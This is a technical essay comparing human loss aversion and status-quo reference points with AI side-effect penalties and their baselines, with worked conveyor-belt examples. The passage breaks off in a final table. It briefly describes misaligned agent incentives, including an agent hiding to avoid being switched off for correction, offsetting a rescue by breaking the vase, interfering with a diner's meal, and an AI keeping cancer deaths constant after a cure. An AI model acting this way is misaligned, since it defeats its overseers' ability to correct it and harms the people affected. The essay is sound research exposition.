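# Status-quo reference points and inaction baselines: loss aversion compared with side-effect penalties

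## Loss aversion, side-effect penalties and their points of comparison

Loss aversion is the tendency of people to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It is a central idea in behavioural economics and offers one explanation of why people so often leave things as they are. In AI safety research, a side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the world departs from some baseline, to keep the agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid.

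Loss aversion describes how people choose, while a side-effect penalty is a design for machines. Both measure change from a reference point and count some departures from it against an option. An agent with a side-effect penalty might behave much like a loss-averse person. Where it behaves differently, the cause could be the choice of reference point or how departures from that point count.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

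In the standard economic account of risky choice, people judge each option by where it would leave them, for instance by their total wealth. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, the outcome that counts as neutral. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give maintaining the status quo, the state of affairs when the decision is made, as an example of a neutral outcome.

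A value function then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. A simple way to write it, for a change of size x, is:

v(x) = g(x) for gains, and v(x) = −λ · g(−x) for losses

The function g rises with the size of the change, but more and more slowly. Because of this diminishing sensitivity, an increase in a loss from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the same $100 increase in a much larger loss. It makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, since the second hundred dollars lost hurts less than the first. λ is the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains, and loss aversion means λ is greater than 1. The curve therefore has a kink at the reference point and is steeper for losses than for gains. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) puts the ratio of the slopes at about two to one for small and moderate sums.

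The kink is what produces a preference for the status quo. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tell of an economist who bought some good Bordeaux years ago at $10 a bottle. A bottle would now fetch $200 at auction. The economist drinks one occasionally, but will neither sell at the auction price nor buy another bottle at it. That looks odd, because somebody who values a bottle at less than $200 should sell and somebody who values it at more should buy. Now let λ be 2, ignore the curvature, and suppose the bottle is worth w dollars to the owner when nothing counts as a loss. Selling brings a gain of 200 and a loss that weighs 2w, so the owner refuses whenever w is above $100. Buying brings a gain of w and a loss that weighs 400, so the owner refuses whenever w is below $400. Anywhere between those figures the cellar stays as it is. (The buying half of this sum is the weaker one. In a footnote, Kahneman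 and colleagues say that buyers do not treat the money they spend on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high.)

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave this pattern its general name, status quo bias, meaning a preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. In their loss-aversion explanation, the status quo is the reference point, and what a person would give up by switching weighs more than what the person would get. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built this idea into a formal theory of consumer choice without risk, in which a change of reference point can reverse a person's preference between the same two options. The reference point need not be one of the options. Someone who must choose between a mug and a sum of money, and starts from having neither, compares two gains, while the mug's owner faces the same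 two outcomes and compares a loss with a gain.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions not framed as gains and losses, such as the choice of a car's colour, and concluded that it was "consistent with, but not solely prompted by, loss aversion". Their other possible explanations included the cost of switching, the effort of thinking a decision through again, and regret, which people feel more sharply when a bad result comes from something they did than when the same result comes from doing nothing. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated. Whether the bias exists is a separate question from what causes it, and the comparison with AI agents depends a good deal on the cause.

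### Side effects and the penalty

The AI side of the comparison uses terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent by reward. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, a new state follows, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training looks for one that collects as much reward as possible. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

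*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets, and no designer will think of everything. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they push the world away from "a status quo state that may reflect human preferences". So it may be worth discouraging change in general.

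It can't be all change, though. Krakovna and colleagues set the vase beside an omelette. An agent can reach the other side of the room without breaking the vase, at the price of a little time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat rule against irreversible actions would save the vase and forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted one. A penalty is more flexible:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

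Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d calculates how far s is from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose going around the vase reduces the task reward by 1, making the omelette adds 20, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 4. If β is 0.5, the penalty, counted once, is 2 in both cases. This is more than the reward lost by going around the vase and much less than the reward for the omelette, so the agent avoids the vase but still breaks the eggs. If β is 6, the penalty rises to 24 and the agent doesn't make the omelette. If β is 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.4 and the agent breaks the vase.

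In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had used a formula with the same structure, in a text dated 2015 and with a very powerful AI in mind. They add that the reward for the task should have an upper limit and the penalty should have none, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage.

### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

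The formula leaves b and d open, and a designer can choose them separately. The baseline, b, is the one more like a reference point. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the options with two small conveyor-belt worlds, which can be combined into one. The belt carries a dish of sushi and a vase, and moves one square per step. At the end of the belt, a hungry customer eats the sushi when it arrives, and the vase breaks if it gets that far. A robot beside the belt has the task of rescuing the vase. Suppose the belt needs five steps to bring both things to the end, the robot lifts the vase off at step two, and it is now step six.

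The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. At step six, it still contains a full dish and an intact vase on the belt where they started. This is the oldest of the choices. Earlier work on safe exploration, which tries to prevent disasters while an agent is still learning, rewarded agents for being able to return to the start. Amodei and colleagues describe a penalty on distance from the initial state but call it "very naive", because the agent would not only avoid making changes itself but also resist changes from nature or other agents.

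The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start. In that world, by step six, the customer has eaten the sushi and the vase has broken. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the original version, which compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on, rather than one in which the AI runs but takes only no-ops. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through a wire in a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of the signal being cut off. The AI then compares what it expects given that the signal arrived with what it would expect had the signal failed. They acknowledge the difficulty that people whose AI fails to start will probably try again. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing against a very passive policy, and later work mostly uses the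 no-op version.

The two versions of inaction can have different effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. A robot that stands motionless by the belt still takes up space, and the customer may wonder what it is for. A robot that was never switched on has no such effects, or at least fewer.

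Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. At step six, the sushi is gone in this baseline, but the vase is safe beside the belt, because the rescue happened four steps ago and the baseline includes it. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and a no-op always has zero penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline, for the same reasons.

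A penalty measured against a baseline that updates at every step misses delayed effects. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the robot's last action was something else, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. The usual fix is to use inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer compares a rollout from the present state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalized for putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones, so late effects still count.

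Which baseline is best remains unsettled. Two years after their paper on the stepwise version, several of the same researchers went back to inaction from the start. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommend it because the stepwise version gives an agent no reason to undo a delayed harm once it has taken the action that will cause it.

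Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy, and object that doing nothing is often unsafe. An agent that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash it. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good. On this view, the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes of the default, so they are not side effects and the penalty should ignore them. The highway case seems hard for this position, at least when the agent is already driving, because it is difficult to see the crash as merely what happens by default.

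### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measures use reachability. The reachability of a state y from a state s, written R(s; y), is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from s to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

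Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back from the present state to the baseline state:

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, because the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. It therefore can't increase with further damage, and the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues devised relative reachability to fix this. It is the average, over all states y, of how much less reachable each has become than it would be from the baseline:

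d(s, b) = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

A room with two vases has four possible states: both whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both vases whole, from which all four states are reachable, and γ is 1. Breaking the left vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so the deviation is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

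Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the measure is the average change in how much of each the agent could still collect:

d(s, b) = average over i of |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could obtain from state s onward, with later rewards discounted. (This is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, not the psychological value function of prospect theory.) Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a scaling term so its size does not depend on the units of the extra rewards.

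The two measures also differ in whether they penalize gains, which bears directly on loss aversion. Relative reachability uses a truncated penalty, which counts only decreases in value from the baseline, so an agent that unlocks a cupboard and brings more states within reach is not penalized. Attainable utility uses an absolute penalty, which counts both increases and decreases, so it does penalize unlocking the cupboard. The choice is independent of the rest of the formula, so a designer could use either penalty with either measure. Turner and colleagues defend the absolute penalty with the case of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off for correction. Hiding would preserve more of the agent's options than doing nothing, and a truncated penalty would not penalize that.

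Both measures track changes in what the agent itself can do. The customer's lunch counts only through states that the agent can or cannot bring about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical for this reason. A loss-averse person also counts losses from a personal point of view, but is usually the one who suffers them.

### Interference, offsetting and doing nothing

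People and agents can be compared on three behaviours. Interference is acting to stop a change that the agent did not cause and does not need to stop for its task. The robot interferes if it takes the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a test for interference in which the task reward is set to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. If any policy then scores better than the default one, the agent has an incentive to interfere. A person whose reference point is the earlier state of the world seems to have a similar motive, because any deterioration from that state is a loss, whoever caused it.

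Offsetting is undoing the effects of one's own earlier action to get back to the baseline. The robot offsets if it rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Offsetting is undesirable in this example, but it is often desirable. In another case from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. Lindner and colleagues judge offsetting by what the agent undoes. Reversing a means to the task, like the open door, is desirable, but reversing the task's goal is not. Naiff and Goel would also consider how long ago the change happened, because undoing a recent change is mostly harmless, but other people may have made plans that depend on an older one.

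The third behaviour is a preference for doing nothing, which Lindner and colleagues expect wherever small causes have large effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, deciding a very close election. If the penalty counts all of those effects, it outweighs the benefit of almost any action, and the agent does nothing unless β is very small. But with β that small, the penalty may no longer prevent the damage it was meant to prevent.

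The human counterpart is an heir who leaves a great-uncle's portfolio unchanged, though the heir's psychology is harder to interpret than the machine's behavior. Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". For the heir, these are the same. But the heir might be attached to the present portfolio, which is status quo bias, or might prefer whatever happens without acting, which is omission bias. The two motives would lead to different choices only if the portfolio would change when left alone. The designer of a penalty has to choose in advance between the starting state and the result of doing nothing as the baseline, because on a moving belt the two differ.

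## When the two penalties are the same formula, and when they are not

In the simplest case, a loss-averse person and an agent with a side-effect penalty maximize the same function. This requires a few assumptions, and most of the differences between people and agents come from dropping one of them.

### From loss aversion to a truncated penalty

The value function of prospect theory depends only on gains and losses. In the model of Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), people also care about the outcome itself. Let m be the value of an outcome and r the value of the reference point. (In the last section r was the task reward. Here m plays that part.) Utility is m plus a gain-loss term of weight η. Leaving out diminishing sensitivity:

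U = m + η(m − r), if m is at least r

U = m − ηλ(r − m), if m is below r

Write D for the shortfall, max(r − m, 0), which is zero whenever there is a gain. A loss costs ηλD. Of this, ηD is what the loss would cost if losses and gains had the same weight, and η(λ − 1)D is the extra cost from loss aversion. The ordinary part of the loss and the gains together make up η(m − r), on both sides of the reference point. So a single line covers both cases:

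U = m + η(m − r) − η(λ − 1)D = (1 + η)m − ηr − η(λ − 1)D

If r is fixed, ηr is the same for every option and cannot affect a choice. Dividing everything by 1 + η cannot affect one either. That leaves:

m − β · max(r − m, 0), with β = η(λ − 1)/(1 + η)

A loss-averse person's utility can be rescaled into an agent's task reward of m minus a truncated penalty of weight β, with r as the baseline. When the gain-loss weight η is 1 and the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2, β is 0.5. If the reference point is 10 and the options are worth 8 and 12, the person's utilities are 8 − 4 = 4 and 12 + 2 = 14, and the agent's totals are 8 − 1 = 7 and 12. Doubling the agent's totals and subtracting 10 gives the person's utilities, so the person and the agent rank all gambles over such outcomes the same way.

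If people care only about gains and losses, as in prospect theory, the value is m − r − (λ − 1)D, so β is λ − 1. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives 2.25 as a typical value of λ, which makes β 1.25 in this version and 0.625 in the other version with η at 1. People with different preferences can have the same β. For example, someone with η at 1 and λ at 2 makes the same choices as someone who cares only about gains and losses and has a λ of 1.5. If λ is 1, β is 0 for any η, so a reference point alone does not create a penalty.

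The algebra also works when there are several kinds of outcome, such as money and mugs. Kőszegi and Rabin apply the gain-loss term to each kind separately, and the shortfalls add up. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in one general form that has the same structure:

d(s, b) = sum over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, such as a state to reach or an extra goal to pursue, and wₓ is its weight. In a truncated penalty, f keeps decreases and sets increases to zero, so the penalty is a weighted sum of shortfalls. Because f applies before the sum, a gain from one source, such as unlocking a cupboard, doesn't cancel a loss from another, such as breaking a vase.

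### Whose losses they are

In the person's formula, m appears twice, both as what the person wants and as what the person hates to lose. In a side-effect penalty, the goal and the protected quantity are usually different. The robot earns reward for moving a box, but is penalized for losing access to states or becoming less able to pursue extra goals.

Those extra goals stand in for the correct goal, which the designers failed to write down. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that spills paint, which interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The correct goal may well be one of them. An agent that keeps many goals attainable therefore has a good chance of keeping the correct one attainable, without knowing what it is. Such an agent is more like a house-sitter who leaves everything in place, not knowing what the owner cares about, than an investor who hates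 losing money.

β is harder to interpret than λ because its size depends on the scale of the deviation measure. λ has no units because it is a ratio of two weights on the same quantity, whereas β converts units of deviation into units of reward. An agent with a β of 0.5 is comparable to a person with a λ of 2 only if the designer measures deviation in the same units as reward.

### A reference point that moves

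The algebra works even if the reference point changes, as long as the agent's choices don't affect it. The starting-state and inaction baselines both meet this condition. The stepwise baseline doesn't, because it includes everything the agent did before its last action. The reference point in Kőszegi and Rabin's own model generally doesn't either, because it is what the person recently expected, which depends partly on the person's plans.

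A person who earns 10 a month, and whose reference point is last month's income, gets a chance to earn 12 for one month before going back to 10. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the good month is worth 12 + 2 = 14. But it also raises the reference point, so the next month is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The total is 20, the same as for two ordinary months, so the person has no reason to take the extra work. An agent with β = 0.5 and last month's state as its baseline gets 12 + 9 = 21 and takes the work. The results differ because the reference point r changes from month to month, so ηr is no longer a constant.

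The match still partly holds if the reference point is always the previous outcome and later months count as much as earlier ones. The terms in r then cancel most of the extra weight on m, so between two plans that end at the same income, the person chooses like an agent with a β of η(λ − 1), which is 1 here instead of 0.5. With that β, the agent's total for the extra work is 12 + 8 = 20, and the agent is indifferent, like the person.

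How much the baselines differ depends on whether the world changes on its own. Suppose nothing changes unless the agent changes it. If the agent does nothing from the start, the world stays in its starting state, so the inaction and starting-state baselines are identical. If the agent had skipped only its last action, the world would be as it was one step earlier, so the stepwise baseline is the previous state. Inaction rollouts make no difference, because the state never changes during them.

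In this static world, two of the three baselines never adapt and the third adapts completely at every step. People's reference points may adapt to a degree somewhere in between. Waldner and colleagues note that reference points in real interactions often change with past outcomes, aspirations and comparisons with others.

Even in the static world, the same β produces different total penalties depending on the baseline. If an agent breaks a vase at step 5 of a 20-step task, the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent at that step and at each of the 15 steps that follow, while the stepwise baseline penalizes it only once.

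### Two kinds of asymmetry

A truncated penalty has the same asymmetry between gains and losses as loss aversion. An absolute penalty, β · |m − r|, is the same for gains and losses, but it is asymmetric between acting and not acting. With the stepwise baseline, a no-op has zero penalty, and any other action has a penalty of zero or more. This asymmetry is closer to omission bias than to loss aversion.

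When the penalty and the task reward concern the same quantity, a symmetric penalty can produce loss-averse choices. After an absolute penalty, a gain of 1 is worth 1 − β and a loss of 1 is worth −(1 + β). If β is 1/3, these values are 2/3 and −4/3, and the agent chooses exactly like a person with a λ of 2. But if β is above 1, the agent avoids gains, which no value of λ can reproduce.

In most side-effect problems the quantities are different, and the two penalties then differ at any β. An absolute penalty penalizes unlocking the cupboard however small β is, while a loss-averse person, like an agent with a truncated penalty, would not object.

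### How the penalty grows with the damage

The algebra so far has left out diminishing sensitivity. When it is included, the two formulas no longer match, even if the reference point is fixed. The value function still contains a truncated penalty, (λ − 1) · g(D), where g is the curve from the last section. But the rest of the function is now an S-shaped curve centred on r, so r no longer cancels when options are compared.

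Unreachability is flawed because it stops rising after the first broken vase. Diminishing sensitivity has a similar but much weaker effect in humans. Waldner and colleagues give 0.88 as a typical exponent for the human curve, so doubling a loss makes it feel about 1.84 times as bad.

Relative reachability is in between. In the two-vase room, breaking the second vase added half as much as breaking the first. With more vases, and every combination of whole and broken ones counted equally, breaking k of them gives a deviation of 1 − 0.5^k, so the third vase adds 0.125 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The measure rises with the amount of damage, but in this room it soon nearly levels off. A designer could avoid that by using attainable utility with a separate extra goal of keeping each vase whole. The table gives each penalty as a multiple of the penalty for one vase.

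| Measure | 1 vase | 2 vases | 10 vases | 100 vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Human value function, exponent 0.88 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 57.5 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

This matters most when there is risk. Suppose an agent must either break one vase for certain or take an even chance of breaking a hundred. Under unreachability, the gamble has half the expected penalty, so the agent gambles. Under relative reachability, the expected penalties are almost equal. A person with the human curve would break the single vase, since the gamble is about 29 times as bad (ignoring how people distort probabilities). Diminishing sensitivity makes people somewhat reckless about losses, but a saturating penalty can make an agent far more reckless.

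The baseline also affects the penalty. The stepwise baseline measures unreachability afresh at every step, so breaking a hundred vases one at a time incurs a total penalty of 100, compared with 1 for sweeping them all off the shelf in one action.

### Harm compared with a default action

The closest formal bridge between the two literatures is a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. To measure the harm, they compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

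harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The formula for benefit is the formula for harm with the two utilities swapped. Harm is a truncated penalty whose baseline is the result of the default action. If the default is to do nothing, this is an inaction baseline. Unlike side-effect penalties, harm measures loss in the utility of the person affected, not in the states or goals within the agent's reach.

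Their first theorem is that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make an agent harm-averse, Richens and colleagues subtract β times the harm from its utility. By the theorem, the agent then maximizes:

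expected utility of the default + expected benefit − (1 + β) · expected harm

The first term is the same for every action. Benefits have weight 1 and harms have weight 1 + β, so β is λ − 1, as it is for a person who cares only about gains and losses.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive, but they say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, since it never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, as the theorem requires.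 With β at 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Ordinary loss aversion would not distinguish between these treatments. Kőszegi and Rabin compare every possible outcome with every possible reference outcome, as if the two were independent. If the reference point is the prospect of going untreated, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments. The losses are equal because loss aversion depends on how likely death is, whereas counterfactual harm depends on who would have died anyway. The designer of an inaction baseline must likewise decide whether chance events turn out the same way in the baseline as in the actual world.

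Richens and colleagues prove that the distinction matters for any agent trained on outcomes alone. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the action, its context and its outcome, some change in the outcome probabilities would make the objective favour a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent on the new outcomes would not help. Loss aversion around a fixed reference point is an objective of this kind. A harm-penalized objective never favours a strictly harmful action. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is in practice.

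Counting harm can still bring a large gain. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trial data to calculate doses of the drug aripiprazole. A slightly lower dose than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. With β at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In terms of loss aversion, that β is equivalent to a λ of 101. Such a weight may be appropriate in medicine, but it is far above the ratio of about two that people show in experiments.

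### Choosing the default

Whether inaction counts as harm depends on the default action, which Richens and colleagues let the user choose and which need not be doing nothing. In their example, clinical guidelines require Treatment 1, so that is the doctor's default, and giving no treatment counts as harm. A passing stranger's default is no treatment, so a stranger who gives none has only failed to help.

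*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. On its definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below the default utility and causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs but had no reason to expect them, so the default is his utility without them, and Batman does not harm him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default is plausibly his utility with the clubs, and keeping them harms him. This default behaves much like a reference point based on expectations.

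In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers turn the definition into an amount. For each alternative outcome that the action prevented, the harm is:

max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility)

The total harm is the largest of these amounts. The default can also be a range. If the default for a child's birthday present is $15 to $20, a present in that range is neither a harm nor a benefit, a cheaper one is a harm, and a more expensive one is a benefit. The value function of prospect theory has no such neutral range, because gains turn into losses at a single point.

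Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default in the medical example, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, and no treatment would be preferable to Treatment 2. This is a good objection to a rule that only minimizes harm, but it is weaker against a harm-penalized utility. There, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1β, so no treatment scores higher only if β is above 3. Beckers and colleagues use being cured as the default and include the other treatment among the alternatives, and they find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%.

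Richens and colleagues reply that a default level can miss harms that someone else compensates for. If a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague then gives Bob the same amount, Bob is back at the default level and the theft no longer counts as harm. Comparing the theft with a default action, and leaving out the colleague's response, avoids this problem.

### Measuring harm from data

In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) reached the same algebra from statistics. If a life saved by treatment has a weight of 1 and a life lost to it has a weight of λ, the value of treating is the average effect, minus (λ − 1) times the probability of harm, minus the cost of treatment. Even a perfect randomized trial does not determine the probability of harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. In the medical example,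 a trial of either treatment would find 80% survival with treatment and 50% without, which is compatible with any probability of harm from 0 to 0.2.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to get around this problem. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) limit the worst-case harm consistent with the data, measured against the policy already in use. They then prioritize groups of patients for a change of treatment by expected gain per unit of worst-case harm. They discuss an example from Mueller and Pearl (2023) in which a treatment saves 49% of men and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. The average effect is clearly positive, but treating men is worthwhile only if λ is below 2.33, which is just above the typical human value of 2.25.

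Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize harm in sequential decisions. The penalty at each step is β times the harm rate, the probability that the chosen action gives a worse outcome than a reference action in the same state. Using data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with β set to 5 and outcomes assumed to be uncorrelated across treatments, their method cut the harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081, but the average outcome also fell, from 6.06 to 5.11.

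Their formula is very close to a side-effect penalty with a stepwise baseline, and it has two familiar weaknesses. The harm rate is the same for a slight setback as for a disaster, although they also define a harm value that reflects the size of the loss. The comparison covers only the immediate outcome, so an action incurs no penalty for damage it causes three steps later. Side-effects researchers addressed this second weakness with inaction rollouts.

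*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same notion of harm to an AI's beliefs about its own decisions. Under one of its theorems, an observer can infer from the AI's behaviour roughly how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause, compared with a default decision that the observer has to specify.

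## What each baseline makes an agent do: a worked example

The formulas alone give little feel for how an agent with a particular baseline behaves. Most of the differences show up with one object on a conveyor belt and a robot that stands beside it for four steps. The object has a measured value of 1 while it is intact and 0 once it is gone. It goes off the end of the belt at step 2 unless the robot takes it off just before. The robot has three options:

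- Leave the object alone. Its values over the four steps are 1, 0, 0, 0.
- Take it off and keep it off. The values are 1, 1, 1, 1.
- Take it off and put it straight back on the last square, so that it goes off the end one step later. The values are 1, 1, 0, 0.

The penalty weight β is 1, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and for now there are no inaction rollouts.

### Three paths under three baselines

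The starting-state baseline is 1 at every step. If the robot leaves the object alone, the value falls 1 below this baseline at steps 2, 3 and 4, so the penalty is 3. The inaction baseline is 1, 0, 0, 0, which matches the values on that path, so the penalty is 0. If the robot keeps the object off the belt, the value is 1 above the inaction baseline at three steps. The absolute penalty is then 3, and the truncated penalty is 0.

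The stepwise baseline depends on what the robot has already done. At step 2 the robot has just lifted the object. Had it stood still instead, the object would be gone, so the value is 1 above the baseline. From step 3 on, the baseline includes the rescue, so the deviation is zero unless the robot puts the object back. If it does so with its next action, the baseline at step 3 is 1 but the actual value is 0, and both kinds of penalty count that shortfall.

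| Baseline | Penalty | Leave it | Keep it off | Put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | truncated | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Starting state | absolute | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Inaction | truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | absolute | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | truncated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | absolute | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two starting-state rows agree because the object is never worth more than it was at the start.

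### A diner's plate and a vase

Suppose the object is a plate of food, a diner is waiting at the end of the belt, and the robot's task has nothing to do with either. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of 3 if the diner eats and none if it takes the plate away, so it takes the plate. This is interference, and the robot has no reason to do it under either of the other baselines.

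With a truncated penalty, the robot incurs no penalty for taking the diner's plate under either inaction baseline, so it would carry the plate off if that let it finish its task a little sooner. Only the absolute penalty discourages this, with a penalty of 3 under the inaction baseline and 1 under the stepwise one.

Suppose the object is a vase, which breaks at the end of the belt, and the robot receives a single reward of 2 for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline and an absolute penalty, leaving the vase scores 0, keeping it off scores 2 − 3 = −1, and putting it back scores 2 − 1 = 1. So the robot lifts the vase off, then offsets the rescue by putting it back. A larger reward doesn't change this, because the robot receives it either way and putting the vase back always lowers the penalty by 2. Turner and colleagues compare this behaviour to building a car and immediately taking it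 apart. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a grimmer case, in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths the same as before.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent correctly keeps the vase off, which scores 1 more than putting it back under either kind of penalty. The starting-state baseline leads to the same choice by a larger margin.

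In both the plate and the vase examples, an object on the belt is about to be lost and the robot can prevent it. The tasks differ, but the penalty doesn't depend on the task. A starting-state baseline therefore favours the rescue both times, which happens to be correct for the vase and wrong for the plate. Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about what in the world is already arranged to suit people: the initial state for the starting-state baseline, the processes already under way for inaction, and processes that people keep rearranging in response to the agent for stepwise inaction. The diner's lunch is a process already under way, so an agent that protects the initial state wrongly interferes with it.

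The row of zeros for truncated inaction depends on the example having only one source of value. Relative reachability counts every state, including those in which the vase is broken. Suppose the robot would need two steps to break the rescued vase. With γ at 0.9, the reachability of a broken-vase state is 0.81, compared with 1 in the baseline, where the vase is already broken. This small shortfall recurs at every step, and the robot can remove it by breaking the vase. With γ at 1, the shortfall disappears because the robot can still break the vase and the number of steps no longer matters. Krakovna and colleagues give this as the reason the undiscounted, truncated version creates nothing to offset.

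In the table, only the stepwise baseline with a truncated penalty leaves both the plate and the rescue alone and still penalizes breaking the vase afterwards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses this combination, which does well here partly because the vase breaks immediately after the robot puts it back. If the robot puts it back one square further from the end, the values are 1, 1, 1, 0. The damage is then a delayed effect, which this baseline misses without rollouts, so the penalty falls from 1 to 0 although the robot still breaks the vase.

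### Loss-averse choosers at the belt

A person at the belt who cares about the object can have either kind of reference point. Losing the object counts as a loss at each step if the reference point is the status quo. With an inaction reference point, the person treats the object as already lost, so saving it counts as a gain. We assume that λ is 2.25 and ignore diminishing sensitivity and any value apart from gains and losses.

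| Reference point | λ | Leave it | Keep it off | Put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2.25 | −6.75 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Status quo | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
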